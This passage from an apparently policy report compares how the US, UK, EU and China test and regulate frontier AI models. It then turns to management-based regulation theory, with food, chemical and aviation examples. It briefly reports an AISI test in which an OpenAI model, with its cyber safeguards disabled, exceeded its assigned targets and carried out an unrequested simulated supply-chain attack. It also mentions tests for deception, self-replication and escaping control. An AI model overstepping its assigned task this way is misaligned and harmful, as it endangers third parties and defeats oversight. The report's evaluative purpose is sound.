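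The relevant section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, but companies have found it hard to treat the government's requests as optional. Three weeks after Trump signed the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. CNBC then reported, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that OpenAI and Anthropic would need government approval for the lists of partners that receive their restricted cyber models. Both companies had previously chosen these partners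 themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests models for help with chemical and biological weapons and with hacking, for signs they could escape human control, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. It routinely does so before release, and always with the developer's consent. In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" with developers let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. The letter, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, cites GPT-6 Astra as one model AISI tested before release.

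AISI published results from its Astra tests on 28 September. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In 29.2 percent of runs in a fully simulated environment, Astra went beyond its assigned targets and, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

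A test like this gives the public information it might not get from the company, and a government institute has less reason than the developer to present the result favourably. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI published its findings, so customers and Parliament couldn't read them before the model went on sale. Testing before release gives the developer time to fix a problem, but AISI has no power to delay the sale.

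AISI also can't choose which models it tests. If a developer withholds a model, AISI can say so, but it can't demand a copy. Its published results therefore cover only the models that companies were willing to submit, and may leave out the ones it most wants to test.

### The EU's power to demand access

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and they come in three steps. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other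 technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to fix a violation or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses access risks the same fines as one that breaks the Act's other rules for these models. Neither CAISI nor AISI can impose a similar penalty. However, Article 92 is a conditional power to investigate and does not set up routine tests before release. The AI Office is supposed to rely first on what the developer has written, and if it finds a model report convincing, the Act does not expect it to go further.

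The AI Office took the first step in late August, within four weeks of getting its powers, when it sent formal requests for information to two groups of companies. Mondaq, a legal news service, dates the requests to 29 August. Other accounts give 24 August, which is more plausible because it was a Monday and the 29th was a Saturday.

The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they keep their models safe and secure, how they monitor them after release, and how they use independent external evaluators. Answers to the last question could show how many companies rely on the Code of Practice's exemption for those that fail to find a qualified evaluator. The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. These requests concerned copyright and transparency, so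 most of the companies known to have received a request were not asked about catastrophic risk.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Mondaq says the office may next carry out an evaluation under Article 92, and reports none under way. The office could have opened one since then without announcing it. Until there is a public example, we won't know how much access the office would ask for, how long an evaluation would take or whether a company would contest it in court.

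### China's tests before filing

The Chinese government has a legal right to test models and uses it before a service opens to the public. Article 19 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical support. A provider that needs to file its service sends its security assessment, question bank and list of blocked keywords to the provincial cyberspace office, and gives officials access to the model. The office checks the documents and tests the model with its own questions. If the service passes, the office sends the file to the Cyberspace Administration of China in Beijing, which reviews it and can test the model again.

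The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were putting large batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, many of the questions about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures. An employee of one company said they had carried out the audit in its conference room. The company failed at first, for reasons its staff did not fully understand, and spent months adjusting the model before it passed. It had to satisfy the officials before it could open its service to the public, whereas developers in the US and Britain can release a model against an evaluator's advice.

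The tests are also common. The Cyberspace Administration had completed filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Services that connect to a filed model need only a lighter registration, and local offices had registered another 105 of these. The authorities publish the names of approved services but not their test results, so outsiders can't see how close a model came to failing or what it had to change.

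It is harder to establish who does the technical work, because officials do not usually disclose which institute, if any, tested a particular model. Provincial offices can draw on specialist institutes. State bodies with relevant expertise include CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

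The clearest Chinese tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks take place outside this procedure. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute that helped write the voluntary framework with red and yellow lines, published a technical report on tests of Chinese and foreign models under that framework. The tests covered risks including hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, manipulation, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but many crossed yellow lines, especially for persuasion.

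Whether this counts as state testing depends on how one regards the laboratory. The state backs it, but it also develops its own models, and it published the tests as research. Providers did not have to pass them to file a service. The laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes with no regulatory power, which its founders presented in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes. Chinese security agencies may test models for these risks in secret, as the NSA now does, but such a programme would leave little public trace.

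### One model family, three jurisdictions

Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows how these rights worked in practice. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a long system card. By the company's account, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to selected partners so that they could repair their systems first. California required a transparency report for a new model, but no government otherwise required the system card or the restricted release.

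Government testers already had Mythos Preview. CAISI was reportedly evaluating it that month, and AISI published its results, the most detailed from any government, within a week of the announcement. One AISI test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

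Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. Still, one complete success shows that the capability exists, and AISI's figures supported Anthropic's claim that this model was unusually dangerous.

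The European Commission waited months for access to Anthropic's model. In April it could only ask, because its enforcement powers were still more than three months away. Its position was weaker still because those powers are designed for models on the EU market, and Anthropic was not selling the model generally in Europe. The Commission would face the same difficulty today if a developer supplied a model only to American organisations, since the AI Act probably doesn't apply to a model that nobody in Europe can buy.

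In June Anthropic introduced two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to their system card, Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore judged that it could release the models. The US government disagreed and placed both under export controls. The controls barred Anthropic from supplying them to any foreign national, which effectively took them off the market, as Forlini describes. The government restored access after weeks of negotiations, during which it worked with Anthropic to strengthen security.

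Export controls are a trade power, and their use here had little to do with CAISI's agreements or the new executive order. But they gave the government a way to stop a release, which neither the agreements nor the order did. The White House calls its testing framework voluntary, and legally it is. But after June, developers had good reason to cooperate, because the government might use export controls again if one refused to share its next model with federal testers.

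The UK's AISI lost access in September, when Anthropic did not give it the next version, Mythos 5.1, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as part of a wider problem for the institute, because the White House had by then asked developers to have their models tested in the United States first.

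### The American request to test first

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted time to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. Politico cited a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

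The American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Astra is consistent with this, since US agencies could have finished their review before AISI started. But if American testers take the full 30 days and the developer keeps to its release date, AISI may get only a few days, or none. The request was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week in New York proposing that AISI take a leading role in international AI safety. His government replied that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

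The request may not explain the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following the request, but the company's explanation was that only American organisations had the model.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in the *Straits Times*, reported that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Even with the reversal, neither American nor British law would require the companies to share their models with AISI.

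## Whether the four systems have converged

Since 2023, the EU and several US states have begun requiring similar documents from developers. Britain gets much the same documents without requiring them. In 2023, China was already requiring companies to assess public chatbots and get official approval for them, and it still bases that approval mainly on the chatbots' content. The case for convergence is therefore strong for documents, weaker for testing, and weakest for the legal power to act on a bad result.

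### The case for convergence

CSIS published the most detailed case, a comparison of nine frameworks, in August 2026. Six are US state bills: California's S.B. 53 and its vetoed predecessor S.B. 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's S.B. 315, and unfinished bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal by Anthropic. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over the frameworks of Google and OpenAI because Anthropic wrote it as a recommendation to legislators around when they were debating the main state bills.

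All nine share the core of the Seoul commitments: a published safety framework (often redacted), risk assessment and risk reduction. CSIS calls this an "emerging global baseline".

CSIS also provides evidence of change over time, which any claim of convergence needs. As the state bills moved through the legislatures, they lost their most disputed provisions and became more alike. An early version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to withhold high-risk models, and it defined covered models partly by training cost. The final version drops both provisions and adopts California's revenue test. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill built around the same core measures.

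But CSIS finds agreement only on how to govern a model. On what to govern, the frameworks differ in four ways:

- Who has duties: S.B. 53 covers only developers, S.B. 315 also covers auditors, and S.B. 1047 would have covered companies that rent out computing power.
- Which models count: the EU's computing threshold is lower than California's, and the AI Office can designate smaller models.
- Which risks count: the American bills stop at weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and, in most cases, loss of control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
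- How bad the harm must be: in the EU a single death is a serious incident, far below the American definitions of catastrophe.

The EU's lower threshold covers many more models than California's. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. On those figures, the EU's heaviest duties would apply to about 18 models and California's to three at most. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training computation secret.

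CSIS's sample is also narrower than the word "global" suggests, because it includes no Chinese or British law. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit but has no frontier AI law to include. China has had a binding rule since 2023, which CSIS left out. Six of the nine texts come from US states whose lawmakers coordinated with one another, so they can't be counted as six independent cases. CSIS makes a good case that the US states and the EU have converged on documents, but its evidence can't show whether all four systems have.

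### The risks that Washington and Beijing name

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security-policy centre, extends the claim to China. It argues that the major powers now worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. In its view, they are also moving towards tests before release and a threshold of around 10²⁶ operations.

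The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess four risks, and China's leading voluntary framework, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets red lines in nearly the same four areas. Both include manipulation, which the US state laws leave out. The Chinese framework's list of risks is therefore closer to the EU's than California's is.

In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But he added that their approaches "will not always converge" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay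 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Governments can exchange testing methods without adopting the same rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated on nuclear safety.

An earlier and more systematic study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), also found common ground. It compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the documents were collected in April 2024, so the study shows similarity only at that date, and Trump has since revoked one of the main American texts, Biden's executive order. Some of the strongest agreement was also on broad topics, such as transparency towards users, where governments can agree without committing themselves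 to much.

The Geneva article wrongly treats guidance as law. It says that Shanghai AI Laboratory "requires" tests for extreme risks before release, but the laboratory has no authority over other developers.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It claims an "emerging global convergence" around safety frameworks, but its main recommendation is that China should require developers to have them and to test for catastrophic risks. China would not need that advice if it had already converged with California and the EU on this point. The paper does give good evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and that year's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

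### The case against

The simplest objection to the claim of convergence is that documents with similar content can have very different legal force. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn that policy instruments "cannot be treated as interchangeable", since voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than a statute yet carry no penalty. The Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice both tell a company to withhold a model whose risks it can't reduce enough. A company that ignores this in Britain risks damage to its reputation, while in the EU it risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if the Commission finds that it has also broken the AI Act.

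China's tests also check mainly for forbidden content, while the American and British ones check for dangerous capabilities, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. China has moved somewhat toward testing capabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, which tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often the models let non-professionals produce complete attack code, which is close to what a Western cyber evaluation measures. But CAICT published this as research, and developers do not have to pass the test to release a model.

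The comparison is even harder because US test results remain classified or unpublished. American and British testers may hold models to the same standard, but outsiders cannot check.

There is also an older argument that the systems come from political traditions too different to merge. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes three distinct approaches. The EU combines product safety with fundamental rights, the United States relies on markets and existing agencies, and China mixes central direction with competition between localities. The paper covers AI law as a whole, from deepfakes to hiring software, so its account is compatible with convergence in the small part that deals with frontier models. Parts of it are also out of date, because it was written when S.B. 1047 was awaiting the governor's signature and Biden's order was still in force.

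Governments that have adopted similar policies may still be slow to carry them out. The World Internet Conference used public information up to August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This fits Pollitt's stages of convergence, in which governments adopt the same ideas well before their organisations work in the same way.

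### The five questions, in 2023 and 2026

The table gives the answers to the five comparison questions for the end of 2023 and late 2026. The American column includes the individual states, which considerably affects the result.

| Question | Date | China | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment? | 2023 | Provider, by law | Developer, reporting to Washington under Biden's order | No duty yet | Developer, by choice |
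| | 2026 | Provider or a firm it hires, by law | Developer, by state law | Developer, by law | Developer, by choice |
| Who sets its criteria? | 2023 | State, in general terms | Mostly the developer | No rule yet | Developer, with government advice |
| | 2026 | State, with pass marks for content | State laws list subjects and harms; developer sets thresholds | Code lists four risks; developer sets thresholds | Developer |
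| Who tests the model? | 2023 | Provider and cyberspace offices | Developer; federal institute just founded | Developer | Developer; state institute just founded |
| | 2026 | Provider and cyberspace offices | Developer and federal testers | Developer and outside evaluators, with exemptions | Developer and AISI |
| Do state testers enter by right or by invitation? | 2023 | Right | Invitation | No power yet | Invitation |
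| | 2026 | Right | Invitation | Right, apparently unused | Invitation |
| What follows a bad result? | 2023 | No filing, so no public launch | Developer decides | No rule yet | Developer decides |
| | 2026 | No filing, so no public launch | Developer decides, unless Washington uses export controls | Signatories must fix or withhold the model; Commission can restrict or recall it | Developer decides, but may have promised to withhold the model |

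The systems have converged most on having developers write the assessment. The EU did not require this in 2023 and now has the most detailed requirement. In the United States, the requirement moved from the federal government to the states after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. If "the United States" means only the federal government, the requirement disappeared and there is much less convergence.

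The EU, the US states and the UK have become more alike in their criteria, while China has moved further from them. The EU and the US states have moved towards having the public authority list the subjects and the company set the thresholds. British practice is similar, though no law requires it. China had only general principles for content in 2023, but its standards committee added numerical pass marks in 2024.

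State testing has spread. At the end of 2023, only China had a working system of official review before release, but now American and British officials often test models before release. The EU has the power to test models but may not have used it. Governments also still test for different things.

The four systems have, if anything, diverged on whether public authorities have a legal right to test models. If a system scores 1 for having that right and 0 for lacking it, only China scored 1 in 2023. In 2026 both China and the EU score 1, while the United States and Britain remain at 0. The standard deviation has risen from 0.43 to 0.50, the highest possible for a yes-or-no score. This measure is crude, but it shows how a major new law in one jurisdiction can increase the differences among the four.

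Convergence is harder to judge in what follows a bad result. China and now the EU have powers written for AI that can keep a model off the market. The United States took two models off the market in June 2026, but it used a trade power that long predates frontier AI policy. If we count that power, three of the four governments can now stop a release. Britain has no comparable power over AI.

The four systems have grown more alike in their paperwork and in having government testers, but not in what the government may do without the company's consent. Those powers matter most when the government and the company disagree.

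### Likeness among companies

Another reading is that the systems look alike mainly because of the companies. The largest developers write one framework for all their markets, so officials in Sacramento, Brussels and London read the same documents, whatever their own laws require.

The dates fit this reading. Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, two years before California passed S.B. 53. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most were American, but they included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. Companies in very different legal systems had thus produced the same kind of document, most of them after signing the same commitments at Seoul.

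CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, as further evidence of global coherence. The researchers compared several companies' frameworks with the safety measures in the EU Code and found a great deal of alignment. This is useful evidence about companies but little evidence about states, because the comparison covers only one set of public rules. Some alignment was also to be expected because, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out, the Code requires a framework similar to those companies already had.

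Britain and China offer a better test of whether laws produced these documents. If they did, we would expect to find the documents where the law requires an assessment and not elsewhere. But Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has published a safety framework although no British law requires one. China has required a security assessment since 2023, yet none of the companies on METR's list is from mainland China. On this evidence, whether a developer signed and carried out the Seoul commitments is a better predictor of whether it has such a document than the law of its home country is.

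Laws seem to affect how complete the documents are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

The companies' frameworks also differ more than their tables of contents suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 practices that the British government had set out around the Bletchley summit, and the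 best company met 82 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but companies seem to do better against lists of AI safety practices than against the standards of older dangerous industries.

Similarities among companies' frameworks are also less stable than similarities among laws, because a company can change its framework for every market at once. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. This left British, European and American officials with a weaker promise, although none of their governments had changed its policy.

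### Whether Chinese developers fit

The four systems did not converge for most of this period. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, sixteen at the summit and four later. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), had still not published a framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the EU Code and listed a framework for each of five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Zhipu.

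Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, pledging to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A July 2025 revision extended the commitments to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". But a Concordia AI survey, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without disclosing the results.

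The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, along with its national standards, gave Chinese developers stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. Chinese developers answer more to officials and less to the public, so a survey of published frameworks will tend to underrate their accountability.

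The best evidence of a change came in November 2026, when Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework uses the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework and sorts models into three zones. The developer can release a green-zone model in full, but restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model and suspends the release of a red-zone model. Before deciding, the developer should simulate an attacker who retrains the model to remove its safeguards, then judge the model by what it can do after that.

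The framework gives Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Anthropic handled Mythos Preview similarly, although it never released the weights.

Among leading Chinese commercial developers, Z.AI now comes closest to the Western pattern, but it doesn't fully fit. Its document makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit the company to apply them to its next model. One document from one company is also weak evidence about Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that put models on the European market. If developers publish these documents for market access, more Chinese developers are likely to do so as the Commission starts to enforce the law.

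Even then, the same headings would cover different controls. Western frameworks are generally designed for developers that keep the model on their own servers, where they can check who the users are, filter their requests and withdraw access. Tse and colleagues explain that a developer loses all three controls once it publishes the weights. They therefore recommend setting a lower danger threshold for open-weight models and removing hazardous material from the training data. Attackers can also often undo the safety training of current models with a small amount of retraining. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights could thus adopt the whole structure of a Western safety framework and still have no way to stop misuse that it discovers after release.

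## The view that the pattern is sound design

The most favourable explanation for the likeness is that governments faced the same problem and each arrived at a sensible answer. On this view, letting developers write their own risk assessments is good policy, and it would still be good policy if governments had plenty of staff and AI companies had no lobbyists. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
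2. The technology changes too fast for fixed technical rules.
3. A firm that has to write a plan for a risk will manage that risk better.
4. State tests keep the firm from writing something false or empty.

Defenders need all four. If writing a plan changes nothing inside the company, the plan informs the government but doesn't improve safety. If it changes only what conscientious companies do, safety at the others depends on the tests. Scholars of regulation worked out much of this argument decades ago for meat plants, chemical works and coal mines, and they specified when the approach fails.

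### Why a government would regulate the plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage at which the state intervenes in a firm's work. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or procedures. A performance-based rule limits the result, such as the amount of pollution, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must identify its hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong, following the regulator's criteria.

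Which kind works best depends on whether the regulator can measure the harm cheaply and whether the firms are similar to one another and change little over time.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm easy to measure | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| Harm hard to measure | Technology rules | Management-based rules |

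Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right cell. The catastrophes that the rules are meant to prevent are rare, so a regulator can't count them and adjust the rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities are an imperfect substitute. The technology is also changing quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI for the first time treated a model it was launching, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for cyber risk on its own scale. By 1 September it had put GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). A legislature that had started drafting technical controls in February would probably still have been drafting them in September.

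The small number of frontier AI firms fits the theory less well. The US workplace-safety rule on hazardous chemicals that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, and a similar environmental rule covered more than 15,000. No inspectorate could learn how each of those plants worked. By contrast, about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and CSIS cites a count of roughly 18 models above the EU's computing threshold.

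A regulator can approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep the plan on file without approving it, or look at it only during an inspection. Coglianese and Lazer think prior approval becomes too expensive when a regulator has many sites and few resources, which appears to be why Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not. That objection is much weaker when there are only a dozen developers. The developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to have them write the plan, but it doesn't follow that they should also make the final decision on whether it is good enough.

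### When a plan changes what a firm does

Firms have some reason to manage risks even when no law requires it. A food company loses customers if its products make them ill, and an AI company might not survive a disaster that its model helped to cause. Coglianese and Lazer use a two-stage model to show when that private interest is enough.

In the first stage, the firm decides whether to plan. Planning costs it *C*, and if it doesn't plan, it expects a penalty *P₁*. In the second stage, a firm that has planned learns *M*, the net payoff from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. If it doesn't carry out the plan, it expects a penalty *P₂*. It therefore carries out the plan only if *M* is greater than −*P₂*, meaning that any net loss from doing so is smaller than the penalty it expects for not doing so. With no penalties, there are four possibilities.

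| Does the firm expect planning to pay for itself? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the state must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row is probably the most common. Their example is food, where it is hard to trace an illness to one factory, so the firm doesn't bear the full consequences of its carelessness. The same is likely true of AI misuse, since investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

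Enforcement can also discourage firms from planning. In one of the paper's examples, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the expected result becomes a loss of $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan.

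Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same structure. A developer loses little when a test finds nothing, but a result that crosses a threshold can delay a very profitable release. A law that makes developers act on bad results without setting how thorough their tests must be gives them a reason to test less thoroughly. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this by requiring evaluators to try as hard as a relevant attacker would. California's S.B. 53 has no equivalent standard.

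The size of the penalty also matters in the model. Suppose a safeguard would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $300 million. California can fine the developer at most $1 million per violation, so the fine would hardly affect its decision even if the state were certain to find out. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. That would deter it from skipping a €300 million safeguard only if it put the chance of the maximum fine above one half. Lawsuits, bad publicity and staff resignations also belong in *P₂*, and for a well-known AI company they may outweigh the fines.

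### Rules that the firm writes and the state enforces

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose a stricter arrangement called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, and a public agency approves them. The company then sets up an internal compliance group to enforce them. If managers ignore the group's findings, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The state can also prosecute the company for breaking the approved rules.

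Many of the advantages they list apply to AI. Rules for one company can be simpler and more specific than rules for a whole industry, and the company can revise them without waiting for every competitor to agree. Employees are more likely to respect rules that their own firm wrote. Such rules can also have legal force. American coal mine operators could submit their own plans for supporting the roof. An official of one company went to prison for 60 days after the company departed from its approved plan and a miner died in a roof fall.

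Ayres and Braithwaite expect companies to slip self-serving provisions into their rules without the agency noticing, and they concede that nobody can fully guarantee the compliance group's independence. They would therefore keep some direct government inspection to check on the group. They also exclude certain decisions from negotiation. For instance, they think coal dust in mines should be subject to a national limit, and that a mine that can't meet it should close.

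A regulator must also be able to get tougher. Braithwaite describes this as a pyramid, with cooperation at the base and harsher measures towards the top. The regulator tries the gentler methods first, and firms cooperate partly because they know that harsher ones could follow.

S.B. 53 resembles this scheme in making a company legally answerable for its own framework. But no Californian official approves the framework, and the state sets no outer limit, like the one for coal dust, on the risk a developer may accept. The European Commission's three enforcement steps are closer to the pyramid, although the company still sets the level of acceptable risk. British officials have only the cooperative methods at the pyramid's base. Chinese officials can approve and sanction, but they use these powers mainly for content.

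Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to fail where the regulator can't judge the plans or see whether firms follow them. Firms may comply only superficially or, worse, leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to spot, which are often the hazards for which the state needed the firm's expertise. Vague criteria make this easier and may help firms win over individual inspectors, but highly detailed criteria remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

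State testing can also have a drawback, because companies may leave safety to the government. Ayres and Braithwaite quote a drug company executive in Australia who said of faked research results, "It's not our responsibility. That's their job," meaning the Health Department's. An AI developer could likewise come to treat a government test as permission, particularly if the testers found no problems in the few weeks they had.

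### Evidence from food and toxic chemicals

Since the late 1990s, American meat and seafood processors have had to identify the points at which food could become contaminated, set a limit for each and monitor it. Coglianese and Lazer found poor compliance. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't meet it. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses.

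Yet the food became safer. Salmonella in the department's meat samples fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and the combined rate of seven bacterial infections fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures, so something other than the rule may have caused the improvement. The department had also set limits for Salmonella and tested for it. Even a bad plan may be better than none, but the limits and tests may have caused most of the improvement. That would weaken the case for the AI version, because no government has set a comparable limit for dangerous capabilities.

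*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides stronger evidence from another industry. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear compared plants under these rules with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. The plants that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Because the study compares plants across states, a national trend is less likely to explain the result.

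The study supports the premise that compulsory planning can change what a firm does, which is the hardest of the four to defend in theory. But its finding doesn't transfer easily to AI, for three reasons. First, plants report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Second, cutting waste often saves money. Massachusetts, which required planning, didn't require firms to carry out their plans, but Coglianese and Lazer report that about 80 percent of those surveyed had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability may not save money by addressing it. Third, a state can measure a factory's toxic releases every year, whereas a plan to prevent an AI catastrophe could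 be worthless for a decade without anyone knowing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer check its own designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to judge on its behalf whether designs meet federal standards. Boeing staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

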